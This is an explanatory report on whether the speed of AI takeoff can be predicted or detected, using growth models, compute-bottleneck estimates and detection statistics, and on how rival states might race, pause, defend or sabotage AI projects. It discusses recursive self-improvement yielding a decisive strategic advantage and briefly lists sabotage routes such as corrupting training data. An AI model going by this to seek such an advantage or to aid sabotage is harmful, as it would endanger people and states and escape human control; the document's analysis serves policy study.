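# Whether the speed of AI takeoff can be seen in advance, and how uncertainty about it affects the incentives to race, defend or strike

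## What takeoff speed is, and who would need to see it coming

AI takeoff is the transition from AI systems that roughly match human researchers to systems that far exceed them, and takeoff speed is how fast that transition happens. Takeoff speed became a practical question when AI companies began using their own models for AI research, because a model that does this research helps produce its successor, which may do the research better. If this process speeds up enough, the company or country that enters it first might get so far ahead that nobody could catch up. Rivals who expect this have much stronger reasons to hurry, protect themselves, or attack the leading project while they still can than rivals who expect a gradual takeoff. Nobody yet knows how fast takeoff will be, and governments may have to act before anyone does.

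The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* supplied much of the vocabulary for takeoff speed. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises his scheme: a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. Policy argument now mostly concerns the moderate range, where the difference between four months and eight years matters a great deal to anyone with a rival. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. It focuses on explosions driven by software, meaning better algorithms, data and code, while the stock of computing hardware stays roughly fixed. Software matters most in the near term because a developer can use an improved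 model almost at once, whereas new chips and data centres take years.

Takeoff speed is separate from when takeoff begins, which people in the field call timelines. One forecaster may expect AI to match human researchers in 2027 and take another fifteen years to far surpass them, while another may expect AI to match them only in 2040 but far surpass them within a year. Evidence that takeoff will start soon does not by itself suggest that it will be fast, though timing and speed can affect each other. *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, an essay in the newsletter Strange Cities, warns that a temporary pause in AI development could make the period after it more explosive, in which case a later start would bring a faster takeoff.

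### The feedback loop

The argument for a fast takeoff goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the machines that came after them. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good*). Nobody did, which counts against his timeline but not against his argument about what would follow.

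"Unquestionably" is too strong, however, because Good's premises describe a feedback loop but not how fast it runs. In *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace (2014) asked why intelligence should explode when invested money also produces more money, yet investors expect steady growth. The answer depends on the size of the feedback. Each improvement in AI adds research capacity, but the remaining improvements are usually harder to find. Growth models express this balance as one number, the returns to research effort. If it is above 1, progress speeds up once AI does all the research, and if it is below 1, progress fades.

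Chan and colleagues describe the modern version of the loop in two steps. AI systems add to the research workforce as they get better and faster at research, and the larger workforce then builds better systems, which enlarge it further. If expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's do, the first step alone could let a single leading developer run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers on its computing power. Such companies now employ thousands.

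Chan and colleagues list several frictions that work against this. Good ideas get harder to find, and extra researchers duplicate one another's work. Experiments need computing power and training needs data, and adding researchers does not by itself increase the supply of either. Some tasks may be hard to automate and hold up everything else. A large training run can take three months or more, which sets a minimum for the generation time (the time one turn of the loop takes) unless developers can keep improving the same model without retraining it from scratch.

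The loop is already partly running. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase. Anthropic concedes that code is a poor measure of research, and people there still chose the problems and decided which results to trust. But the human share is shrinking. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures showing that the share of research and development work AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

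### How a lead of months could become decisive

Lead time is the number of months a follower needs to reach the level the leader has now. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. Bostrom's own wording is the starker "complete world domination", quoted in *counter considerations on ai arms races*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. The essay notes that people who favour racing tend to prefer milder terms, such as "robust military superiority", used by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

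To see how the two ideas connect, suppose Arden and Belmar are rival states, and Arden's AI developers are six months ahead. Each side keeps its best models for internal use, and neither can see what the other has. Both have moved at the same pace so far, so Arden is ahead by six months' worth of progress. Now Arden's models take over all of its AI research, and Belmar's will do the same six months later.

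If full automation doubles the pace of progress, then by the time Belmar reaches the point where Arden's takeoff began, Arden has advanced by a year's worth of progress at the old pace. If automation multiplies the pace by ten, Arden has advanced by five years' worth. Either way, Belmar still needs six months to reach Arden's present level, so the lead time has not changed. But the gap between what the two states can do on a given day has grown, tenfold in the second case, and Arden has six months to use it.

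A sudden jump to ten times today's pace is a simplification. Under the central estimates Chan and colleagues use, progress would reach that pace about a year and a half after full automation, provided no other bottleneck appeared. If both states followed that schedule, Arden's lead would by then equal roughly two years of progress at the starting pace and would still be widening.

Whether such a gap is decisive depends on what Arden can do with it. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI able to speed up research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years, and a state that alone had even part of that progress would be hard to resist. Chan and colleagues think a modest lead in military research or operations could become decisive, for example in cyberspace. But they add that new weapons need physical experiments and supply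 chains, which AI can speed up only so much, and that rivals may copy the leader's technology or find that AI helps defenders more than attackers.

In the discussion below Grace's article, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive advantage, especially if most of the world did not expect them. Without such rapid change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. He reckoned that a project with a billion-dollar budget could become a thousand times more productive and still be smaller than the world's militaries. But Chan and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies now deploy more capital, as a fraction of American GDP, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined, so the productivity gain needed to rival those militaries is far smaller than it looked in 2014.

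### Three meanings of "observable"

Whether anyone can see takeoff speed in advance depends on who is looking and when. Predicting the speed means inferring it from past data, theory and experiments before AI does most AI research. Recognising acceleration means noticing, from inside the developer, that the loop has begun to speed up. A rival detects it from outside if it can tell that this has happened without access to the developer's models or records.

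Predicting takeoff speed matters most to legislators, treaty negotiators and military planners, because their work takes years. Chan and colleagues argue that governments must prepare beforehand because an intelligence explosion would move faster than normal policymaking. Anthropic points out that the verification regimes for earlier technologies took decades of building both trust and equipment. If a government learns the speed only when takeoff starts, it will be too late for most of this work.

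Recognizing a takeoff that is under way matters to the developer and to whoever has authority over it, since they can still slow the work or add safeguards. This is hard because progress can also speed up when a company buys more chips, and even a real contribution from AI may increase the pace once without causing further acceleration.

In the best-documented case so far, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the most sensitive evidence had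 several plausible readings, and researchers at both organizations remained unsure how to interpret it.

A rival state, or any partner to an agreement to slow down, needs to be able to detect a takeoff from outside. This is hard because developers use new systems internally first. Chan and colleagues warn that substantial automation of AI research could happen with no outside visibility. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a newsletter commentary on METR's findings (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, AI that builds its own successors), uses Anthropic's models as an example. The argument that progress jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace can be defended only if the unreleased models are left off the plot. METR also judged that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development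 amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Succeeding at one of these tasks does not mean succeeding at the others. Belmar might have an excellent theory of takeoff but no idea whether Arden's takeoff has begun. Or Belmar might learn from a spy that Arden's research now runs at twice its former speed, and still have to guess whether the next doubling is months away or will never come.

### What a rival can do, and what it would need to know

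Belmar can race, restrain itself, defend itself or attack. It can also combine these, as a real government probably would, but each option depends on knowing different things.

Racing means putting more money, chips and people into AI, and perhaps spending less time on safety, in the hope of closing the gap. Belmar would need to know how large the gap is, how much extra effort could narrow it, and how long it has before the gap becomes decisive. If takeoff is slow, arriving six months late may do Belmar little harm, and rushing adds risk for little gain. If takeoff is very fast and Arden's has already started, it may be too late for Belmar to catch up. Arden cannot see how far behind Belmar is, and may take a burst of construction there as a reason to hurry.

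Restraint means slowing or stopping work on the most capable systems. This is safe for Belmar only if Arden does the same, or if takeoff is slow enough for Belmar to notice cheating and recover. Anthropic calls training runs "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and adds that whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead. A faster takeoff makes that lead larger and gives the side that paused less time to detect cheating.

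Defence includes repairing vulnerable software, protecting nuclear forces so that they survive a first strike, and stockpiling medical supplies. It requires the least knowledge of Arden's current models, because most of these measures are useful against many opponents and at many takeoff speeds. Belmar still needs to know which threats will arrive first and whether its defences can be ready by then. Chan and colleagues expect cyberattack and cyberdefence to be able to move at the speed of AI. Vaccines are slower, since people must still manufacture and distribute them however quickly AI designs them.

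A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, while a pre-emptive attack comes from the belief that the rival is about to attack. Chan and colleagues write that the prospect of a decisive lead could prompt "preemptive action", but most of what they have in mind is preventive in these terms. A state that fears an imminent attack looks for evidence that forces are on alert, whereas a state considering a preventive attack relies on a forecast of its rival's strength, and with AI, takeoff speed is a large part of that forecast.

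*My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares this position to that of a country which hears that its enemy will have nuclear weapons next year and must either surrender or gamble on destroying the programme. Belmar, however, does not know the date and cannot be confident that the weapon will be decisive. Arden could not easily reassure Belmar either, because a rising power cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength, which is known as a commitment problem. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* notes that states largely keep their commitments because others can punish them later, and a state far enough ahead might have no punishment to fear.

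An attack on an AI project can be sabotage or an armed strike. Sabotage interferes with the project without open force, for instance by corrupting its training data, tampering with its software or disabling its cooling. An armed strike destroys data centres or power stations with missiles or bombs, and is an act of war. Sabotage may pass for an accident and leaves more room to de-escalate, which is part of its appeal in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal for deterring bids for AI dominance. However, the saboteur may be unable to measure how long the project has been delayed.

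With either method, Belmar would have to be right that takeoff will be fast, that the resulting lead will be decisive, that Arden does not already have that lead, and that the damage will last long enough to matter. It would also need to know where Arden keeps its chips and the copies of its models. If Belmar is wrong about the speed of takeoff, it could start a war to prevent something that was never going to happen.

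Arden could reduce that danger by letting Belmar see that takeoff is slow or has not begun. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* suggests that spying which reveals a rival's progress could reduce the private information that can lead states into war, while spying which steals the capability itself would have different effects. In practice the two are hard to separate. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the company's redactions of METR's findings by saying that an account of what drives the speed-up would give others a roadmap for going faster. Arden would face the same difficulty, because some of the evidence most likely to reassure Belmar would also help Belmar catch up.

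## Growth models of AI that improves AI

The estimate that AI progress would reach ten times its present pace about a year and a half after full automation comes from an equation that economists use for innovation in general. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to model how research drives economic growth. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, name Tom Davidson's compute-centric framework of 2023 as an early formal model of AI takeoff. Several later models adapt Jones's equation, which Chan and colleagues write as

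dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here A is the quality of the software. If this year's algorithms need a third of the computing power that last year's needed for the same result, A has tripled. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the rate at which A rises, and E is the amount of effective research labour.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress increases when more researchers work at the same time. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make twice the progress, while below 1 they make less because they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. At β = 0, a team of fixed size improves the software by the same percentage every year, but above 0 that percentage shrinks as the easy improvements run out.

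While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, E grows in proportion to the quality of the software, A, which Chan and colleagues write as E = kA, where k is a constant. If A measures how efficiently a model runs, the equation is exact, since doubling the efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If A measures how efficiently developers can train a model, a higher A gives them better AI researchers rather than more of them, and the equation holds only if the gain in quality is worth a proportional gain in number. Nobody has tested this assumption, and it may fail for weak models, since even unlimited copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would probably do little for AI research.

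Substituting kA for E gives

dA/dt = k^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, k^λ · A^(λ−β). This rises with A only if λ is greater than β, or in other words if the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, are greater than 1. At r = 1 the software improves at a steady percentage rate.

### Ten times the pace in 17 months

Chan and colleagues set λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Since λ − β is 0.39, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long. For the first doubling they use 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long better software alone now takes to double training efficiency. The next three doublings take 3.4, 2.6 and 2 months, and the ninth takes about two weeks. The pace reaches ten times its starting value during the ninth doubling. All nine doublings together take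 17 months, compared with more than three years at the starting pace.

If the series continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 19 months. That is impossible, so the equation must stop holding before then. Chan and colleagues accept that physical limits must eventually push r below 1, but nobody knows how much progress is possible before that happens. To get 17 months, they therefore have to assume that r stays constant while the software improves about 500-fold.

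The 17-month figure is also less firm than r itself. Whether progress accelerates depends on the ratio of λ to β, but how fast it accelerates depends on the difference between them. A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe, because it would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 1 and r stays at 1.39, the tenfold pace arrives after 23 months instead of 17. An older estimate of the starting pace, that software efficiency triples each year, makes the first doubling last 7.6 months and moves the tenfold point to about 29 months. The tenfold pace could also arrive sooner, because the example starts from today's pace and the arrival of millions of AI researchers could raise that pace at once.

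### Estimating r from papers and budgets

The values of λ and β come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI. Ho and Whitfill estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models by comparing the growth of software efficiency in each field with the number of papers published there. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 per cent credible intervals, which should contain the true value with 90 per cent probability if the model is right, are much wider. The interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, both include 1, so the data for those fields are compatible with progress that fades after full automation.

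Even the interval for language models allows very different takeoff speeds. With β still at 1.01 and a first doubling of 4.5 months, progress reaches the tenfold pace about seven years after full automation if r is 1.07, and five months after if r is 3.21. A government could accept that progress will accelerate and still not know whether it has about seven years or five months to prepare.

The intervals also leave out any error in the proxies. A count of language papers misses some of the work that improved language models. For example, the transformer, the design behind most of them, uses "residual connections", which owe much to research in computer vision. Adding every vision paper would not fix the count, since most have nothing to do with language. For output, Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for each field, so they had to assume that software improved at a constant pace.

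They also counted inputs at OpenAI between 2022 and 2025. Its staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its computing power about 3.7-fold, while software efficiency in the field roughly tripled. With computing power weighted at two thirds of research spending, their formula gives an r just under 1. But this leaves out academic research, which OpenAI also benefits from. Academic labour and computing power have probably grown more slowly, so including them would lower input growth and raise r.

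Chan and colleagues identify a further problem, which probably makes the estimates too high. Computing power grew rapidly throughout the period, and some software improvements help only in large training runs, so part of the apparent improvement in software may be the effect of more chips. Most estimates also ignore gains made after a model's initial training, such as giving it better tools, and counting those could raise r. Nobody has measured either error, so there is no good reason to assume they cancel out.

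### Whether computing power would stop the acceleration

The equation so far includes only research labour and leaves out the fixed stock of chips on which experiments must run. Ho and Whitfill show that if research effort depends on both labour and computing power in a standard production function, with computing power weighted at two thirds, doubling labour alone raises research effort by only about 26 per cent. The effective r then falls to a third of its earlier value, which puts all the central estimates below 1.

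That production function makes a specific assumption about how easily labour can replace computing power, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is high, a company with many researchers and few chips can make up for the shortage by choosing its experiments more carefully. If σ is low, the researchers soon run out of useful things to do while they wait for results.

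Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out when growth becomes explosive with a fixed stock of chips. In the notation used here, with γ (gamma) as the weight of computing power in research, their conditions are:

| Substitution | Effect of adding AI labour to fixed computing power | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| σ > 1 | Research effort keeps growing with labour | r > 1 |
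| σ = 1 | Research effort keeps growing, but much more slowly | (1 − γ) · r > 1 |
| σ < 1 | Research effort reaches a ceiling | β < 0 |

If β were negative, ideas would become easier to find as the software improves, and even a fixed team of human researchers could produce an explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, so in their model a σ below 1 nearly rules out a software-driven explosion.

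The estimate of σ uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If the companies responded by using far more computing power per employee, computing power and researchers must be good substitutes. On this reading of the data, σ is 2.58, well above 1.

Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption. Progress may depend on how many experiments researchers can run at nearly the size of the best current models, rather than on their total computing power. Each such experiment takes more computing power as models grow. Under this assumption, their estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of large experiments also rises.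 Data from the same companies and years are therefore consistent with a possible explosion under the first assumption and with almost no possibility of one under the second, and the data cannot show which assumption is right.

The data are also weak because Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing power. They took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing power went to experiments that year and only 10 per cent to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the estimates of σ unless the true ratio changed over the decade. In that case both estimates could be wrong, and the one based on large experiments could be badly wrong.

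Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, which would remove the bottleneck if experiments stayed the same size. Fixed chips could then run more experiments as well as more AI researchers, so both inputs would grow with A, and the condition would return to r > 1 whatever the value of σ. The bottleneck remains if experiments have to keep up with the largest models, because companies would use the same efficiency gains to train larger models, and the number of large experiments would not grow.

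Much therefore depends on whether small experiments can show what will work at large scale. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models. But Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale also take the most computing power to find and validate. Cunningham and colleagues work through an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to a limit set by the size of the training run. In that case, AI researchers could keep inventing better algorithms, but capabilities would stop rising until somebody built more data centres.

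A σ below 1 would still allow a large acceleration before the ceiling. In an example from Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.83, unlimited AI labour would speed up software progress at most about 30-fold. Economists would not call that explosive growth, but the distinction would matter little to a rival six months behind.

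### Tasks that resist automation, and training runs that take months

The condition r > 1 also assumes that AI does all the research. If AI instead did nine tenths of the work almost instantly, but every project still needed people to do the rest at their old speed, research would go about ten times as fast, and improving the AI further would barely speed it up. Benjamin Jones (2025) finds that the effect of AI on any field of research depends mainly on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks slow the research as a whole.

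The bottleneck can be in the software as well as the staff. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system whose running cost is the sum of the costs of two processes, only one of which AI can improve. Overall progress accelerates at first, but as the cost of the improved process falls, the other process comes to account for nearly all of the total and the acceleration ends. They call this a growth spurt, and they think spurts are likely because AI is better at work that a computer can check quickly. While it lasted, a spurt could look like the start of an intelligence explosion.

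Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, are more optimistic about escaping such limits. They model several research sectors in which advances in one speed up research in the others, and higher economic output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. Tasks that remain hard to automate do not change this result if automation spreads fast enough.

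The result depends heavily on that proviso, and nobody has good data on which tasks will resist automation. It also relies on progress outside software, so it gives limited support to an explosion from software alone. *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, from the research organisation Forethought, puts the chance that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50 per cent, against 65 per cent for better chip designs and 80 per cent for greater chip production. The loops that seem most likely to work are also slower, and new factories are easier for a rival to see.

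Long training runs are a more immediate problem for the 17-month example, because from the third doubling onwards each doubling takes less time than a three-month run. Developers would have to make most of the nine doublings without training a new model from scratch, or use the efficiency gains to shorten the runs, as Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* suggests. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how far either approach can go, and a company that uses the gains to shorten its runs cannot also use them to train larger models. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth can shoot up towards infinity only if the generation time shrinks towards zero.

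Training data could also run short. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to sustain even the current pace of progress. In mathematics and programming, developers have got around this by training models on problems whose answers a computer can check. AI research is similar, since an AI can test a change and see whether it helped. Biology depends more on slow and expensive experiments, so a shortage of data could hold AI back there for longer.

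### How close AI is to the threshold

Cunningham and colleagues try to determine whether AI progress can already sustain its own acceleration without more staff or computing power. They ask how much a slightly better model adds to research effort, and whether that is enough to produce the next improvement sooner than the last. This approach does not require them to assume full automation.

Cunningham and colleagues measure models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Doubling the efficiency of training adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. They also assume that software efficiency and research inputs have both been tripling each year, which makes the return to research exactly 1. At that value, progress keeps its pace only if each doubling of efficiency also doubles research effort. Since a doubling adds about 4.5 points, each extra point must raise research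 effort by about 15 per cent.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point actually adds 9 per cent to engineers' productivity. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, there was no firm evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and by the spring of 2026 Anthropic's staff said that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent a point, compounded. The researchers think the staff were probably exaggerating, so the true figure is likely to be lower. They conclude that AI progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration.

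This conclusion depends heavily on the assumed rate of software progress. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that efficiency across the whole process of building a model improves tenfold a year, rather than threefold. If research inputs still only tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall from 15 per cent to about 7 per cent, below their estimate of the actual gain. But research inputs may have grown faster too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

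The 9 per cent is also an average over more than a year, and recent models probably add more per point than earlier ones. METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), a note by two of the researchers behind the calculation, describes the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft. The two researchers cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues, who cite the same work, judge that AI has not crossed the threshold but that newer systems are probably getting close to it.

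### The missing measurements and who has them

AI companies hold most of the data that would narrow these estimates. To estimate r, researchers need to know how quickly software has improved inside the companies since 2024, when public figures on training became scarce. They also need to know how research spending divides among staff, experiments and running AI models that do research. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the cost of running these models, although this is the part of spending that grows as AI takes over the work.

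The best evidence on σ would come from a company randomly varying how much staff and computing power its research teams get, then comparing their progress. This would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest replacing some of the people with AI labour. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If they expected little from either alone but a great deal from both, that would imply that labour and computing power are poor substitutes. The managers would be guessing, but they already divide real budgets between the two.

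Ho and Whitfill also want tests of whether algorithms discovered on small models still work on large ones, and of how much apparent software progress comes from better data. A university could do part of this, but confirming that a result holds for the largest models takes as much computing power as training one, which only a few companies can afford.

A rival with a leading developer of its own would be better placed than an outside observer to estimate r and σ, because both mainly describe how AI research works rather than how one company works. If the two countries' developers work in similar ways, Belmar could estimate r and σ from its own developers' records without spying on Arden. But it could not tell from those records whether Arden had found a method to which Belmar's estimates no longer apply.

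## Whether early data could tell a fast takeoff from a slow one

Belmar could also set r and σ aside and watch how quickly AI software improves once AI does all the research. Progress keeps speeding up in a fast takeoff and slows down in a slow one, but the two cases look alike for most of the first year.

The comparison below is an illustration based on Jones's equation, not a published forecast. On the fast path, λ − β is 0.39, as in Chan and colleagues' central estimates. On the slow path, it is −0.2, which makes r about 0.8 if β stays at 1.01. Ho and Whitfill's intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning include the values of r for both paths, so the historical data for those fields allow either path.

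Software quality doubles in the first 4.5 months on both paths. Each later doubling takes 24 per cent less time than the last on the fast path, and 15 per cent more on the slow path. The first three doublings therefore take about 10.5 months on the fast path and 15.6 on the slow one.

| Months since full automation | Improvement in software, fast path | Improvement in software, slow path |
|---|---|---|
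| 6 | 2.6-fold | 2.5-fold |
| 10 | 6.8-fold | 4.2-fold |
| 12 | 13-fold | 5.3-fold |
| 15 | 54-fold | 7.5-fold |

After six months, the length of Arden's lead in the earlier example, the paths differ by about 7 per cent. After ten months they differ by about 60 per cent, or seven tenths of a doubling. By the fifteenth month the difference is unmistakable, but progress on the fast path will then reach ten times its starting pace in only about two more months.

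### Whether the measurements are good enough

The 4.5-month doubling time comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The researchers placed 179 models on a single scale of capability and estimated how much less computing power newer models needed to reach a given level. Their central estimate is that the computing power needed falls about sixfold each year, but the range runs from no improvement to 50-fold. Over the first ten months, software improves at an average rate of about tenfold a year on the fast path and 5.5-fold on the slow one, both well within that range.

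Much of the range comes from uncertainty about how much extra computing power improves capability. Ho and colleagues could estimate this only from three families of Meta's Llama models, which gave estimates of 4-fold, 5-fold and 20-fold improvement a year. An error in this estimate changes every month's measured progress by the same proportion, so Belmar could cancel it out by comparing later months with earlier ones. The second five months bring 45 per cent more doublings than the first five on the fast path, and 13 per cent fewer on the slow path.

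That comparison still depends on the noise in individual models' scores. With a fixed stock of chips, seven tenths of a doubling is worth about 0.08 units on the researchers' scale, so Belmar would be looking for a gap little more than half the size of the one between GPT-5 and o3. GPT-5 scored 0.14 units above o3, which OpenAI had released less than four months earlier.

Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data in which capabilities suddenly began to improve twice as fast. With moderate noise, the method detected the change within two to three months. But it also found an acceleration 38 per cent of the time, on average, in simulated data that contained none. Suppose Belmar thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that progress has doubled in pace, and the method never misses a real doubling. A positive result should raise Belmar's estimate to only about 23 per cent. Ho and colleagues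 recommend treating such a result as a reason to investigate further.

On the fast path, the pace doubles after about nine and a half months. If detection took another two or three months, Belmar would find out about a year after full automation, roughly five months before the pace reaches tenfold. Detection would probably take longer than that, because the change on the fast path is gradual, unlike the sudden change in the simulation. Belmar would also need scores for Arden's internal models.

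A real acceleration may not come from AI doing research. Applied to historical data, the method shows frontier progress nearly doubling in pace around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Ho and colleagues think progress after September 2024 was faster than the earlier trend probably because of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) considers a safety threshold based on the rate of AI progress. To find out why progress has sped up, it suggests checking whether developers suddenly began using more computing power and whether AI also improved faster at AI research tasks. The paper adds that the measured rate is always out of date, because the newest model's effect on research appears only in the models built after it.

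Fitting a curve to the data does not solve the problem either. METR found that an exponential curve closely fitted the time horizons of 15 leading models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes half the time. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to the same models and found that growth had passed its steepest point by June 2025. It concluded that the data could not exclude a plateau, not that one was coming. Chan and colleagues describe METR's time horizons as doubling about every three months since 2024, so METR's measurements can be read as showing either continued growth or a levelling off. AI's share of the research work at Anthropic rose between March and August 2026, which is evidence against a plateau, but Ge and colleagues were writing in February,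 before that evidence existed.

### Generation time as well as doubling time

Under Jones's equation, the curve for the fast path has a vertical asymptote at about 19 months, meaning that it rises without limit as that date approaches. Toby Ord's work on the mathematics of intelligence explosions shows that accelerating growth need not have such an asymptote. Suppose a measure of AI grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next, 30 per cent in the one after, and so on. This growth eventually outpaces every exponential, yet the measure is still finite on every future date.

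A vertical asymptote is harder to reach once the model includes the time each turn of the feedback loop takes, called the generation time. Ord proves that an asymptote occurs only if the generation times of infinitely many turns add up to a finite total and the measure of AI eventually passes every limit as the turns accumulate. If the generation time cannot fall below some minimum, even a day, only a finite number of turns fit before any given date, so there is no asymptote however much AI improves per turn.

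Two of Ord's sequences differ little at first. If the first turn takes 6 months and each later turn takes half as long as the one before (6, 3, 1.5 and so on), infinitely many turns fit into 12 months, which makes a vertical asymptote possible. If the nth turn instead takes 6/n months (6, 3, 2, 1.5, 1.2 and so on), ten turns take about 18 months, a hundred take about 31, and the total grows without limit, so there can be no vertical asymptote. The two schedules are identical for the first nine months, and their third turns end only two weeks apart.

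Ord concludes that measurements over a limited period cannot confirm or rule out this kind of explosion unless the observer already knows the form of the equation, because growth can speed up or slow down later. But Belmar does not need to know whether growth would be infinite in theory. Ord points out that even a constant tenfold speed-up would deliver a decade of progress every year.

Doubling time combines how long each round of improvement takes with how much it achieves. A developer that doubles the quality of its AI every three months has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it every six. But the first can use each improvement sooner, while the second makes larger jumps further apart. Belmar would have less time to respond to each larger jump once it arrived, but more time before the next.

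The generation time also helps to show how long an acceleration might last. Ord thinks it plausible that AI research would first shorten the turns towards machine speed, accelerating growth, until the generation time reached a minimum. If each turn kept improving AI by the same percentage, growth would then settle at a very fast but steady rate. A falling generation time is therefore a sign that the acceleration may have further to go. Growth could still accelerate after the generation time stops falling if each turn improves AI by a larger percentage than the last.

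Ord suggests that governments require leading developers to report their generation times, especially for initial training and for later training on problems with checkable answers. Each developer would need to report more than one figure, because it runs several improvement loops at once. An AI agent can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, while a better training method takes months to produce a new model. The fastest loops probably run out of improvements soon if the model itself stays the same, so a large fall in the shortest generation time could mean little. Release dates are a poor substitute for these reports, because developers use new models internally before releasing them.

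If turns take three months, an observer also has only three completed turns to study after ten months, which is very little data for estimating a trend.

### Different measures, different speeds

Progress can look steady on one scale and explosive on another. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved at a roughly constant rate on the Elo scale that ranks players. Elo is logarithmic, so the programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Similarly, the leading AI models gain about 0.55 units a year on the scale that Ho and colleagues built, which is a linear trend. Under their conversion to time horizons, the same gain is an increase of about 7.6-fold a year.

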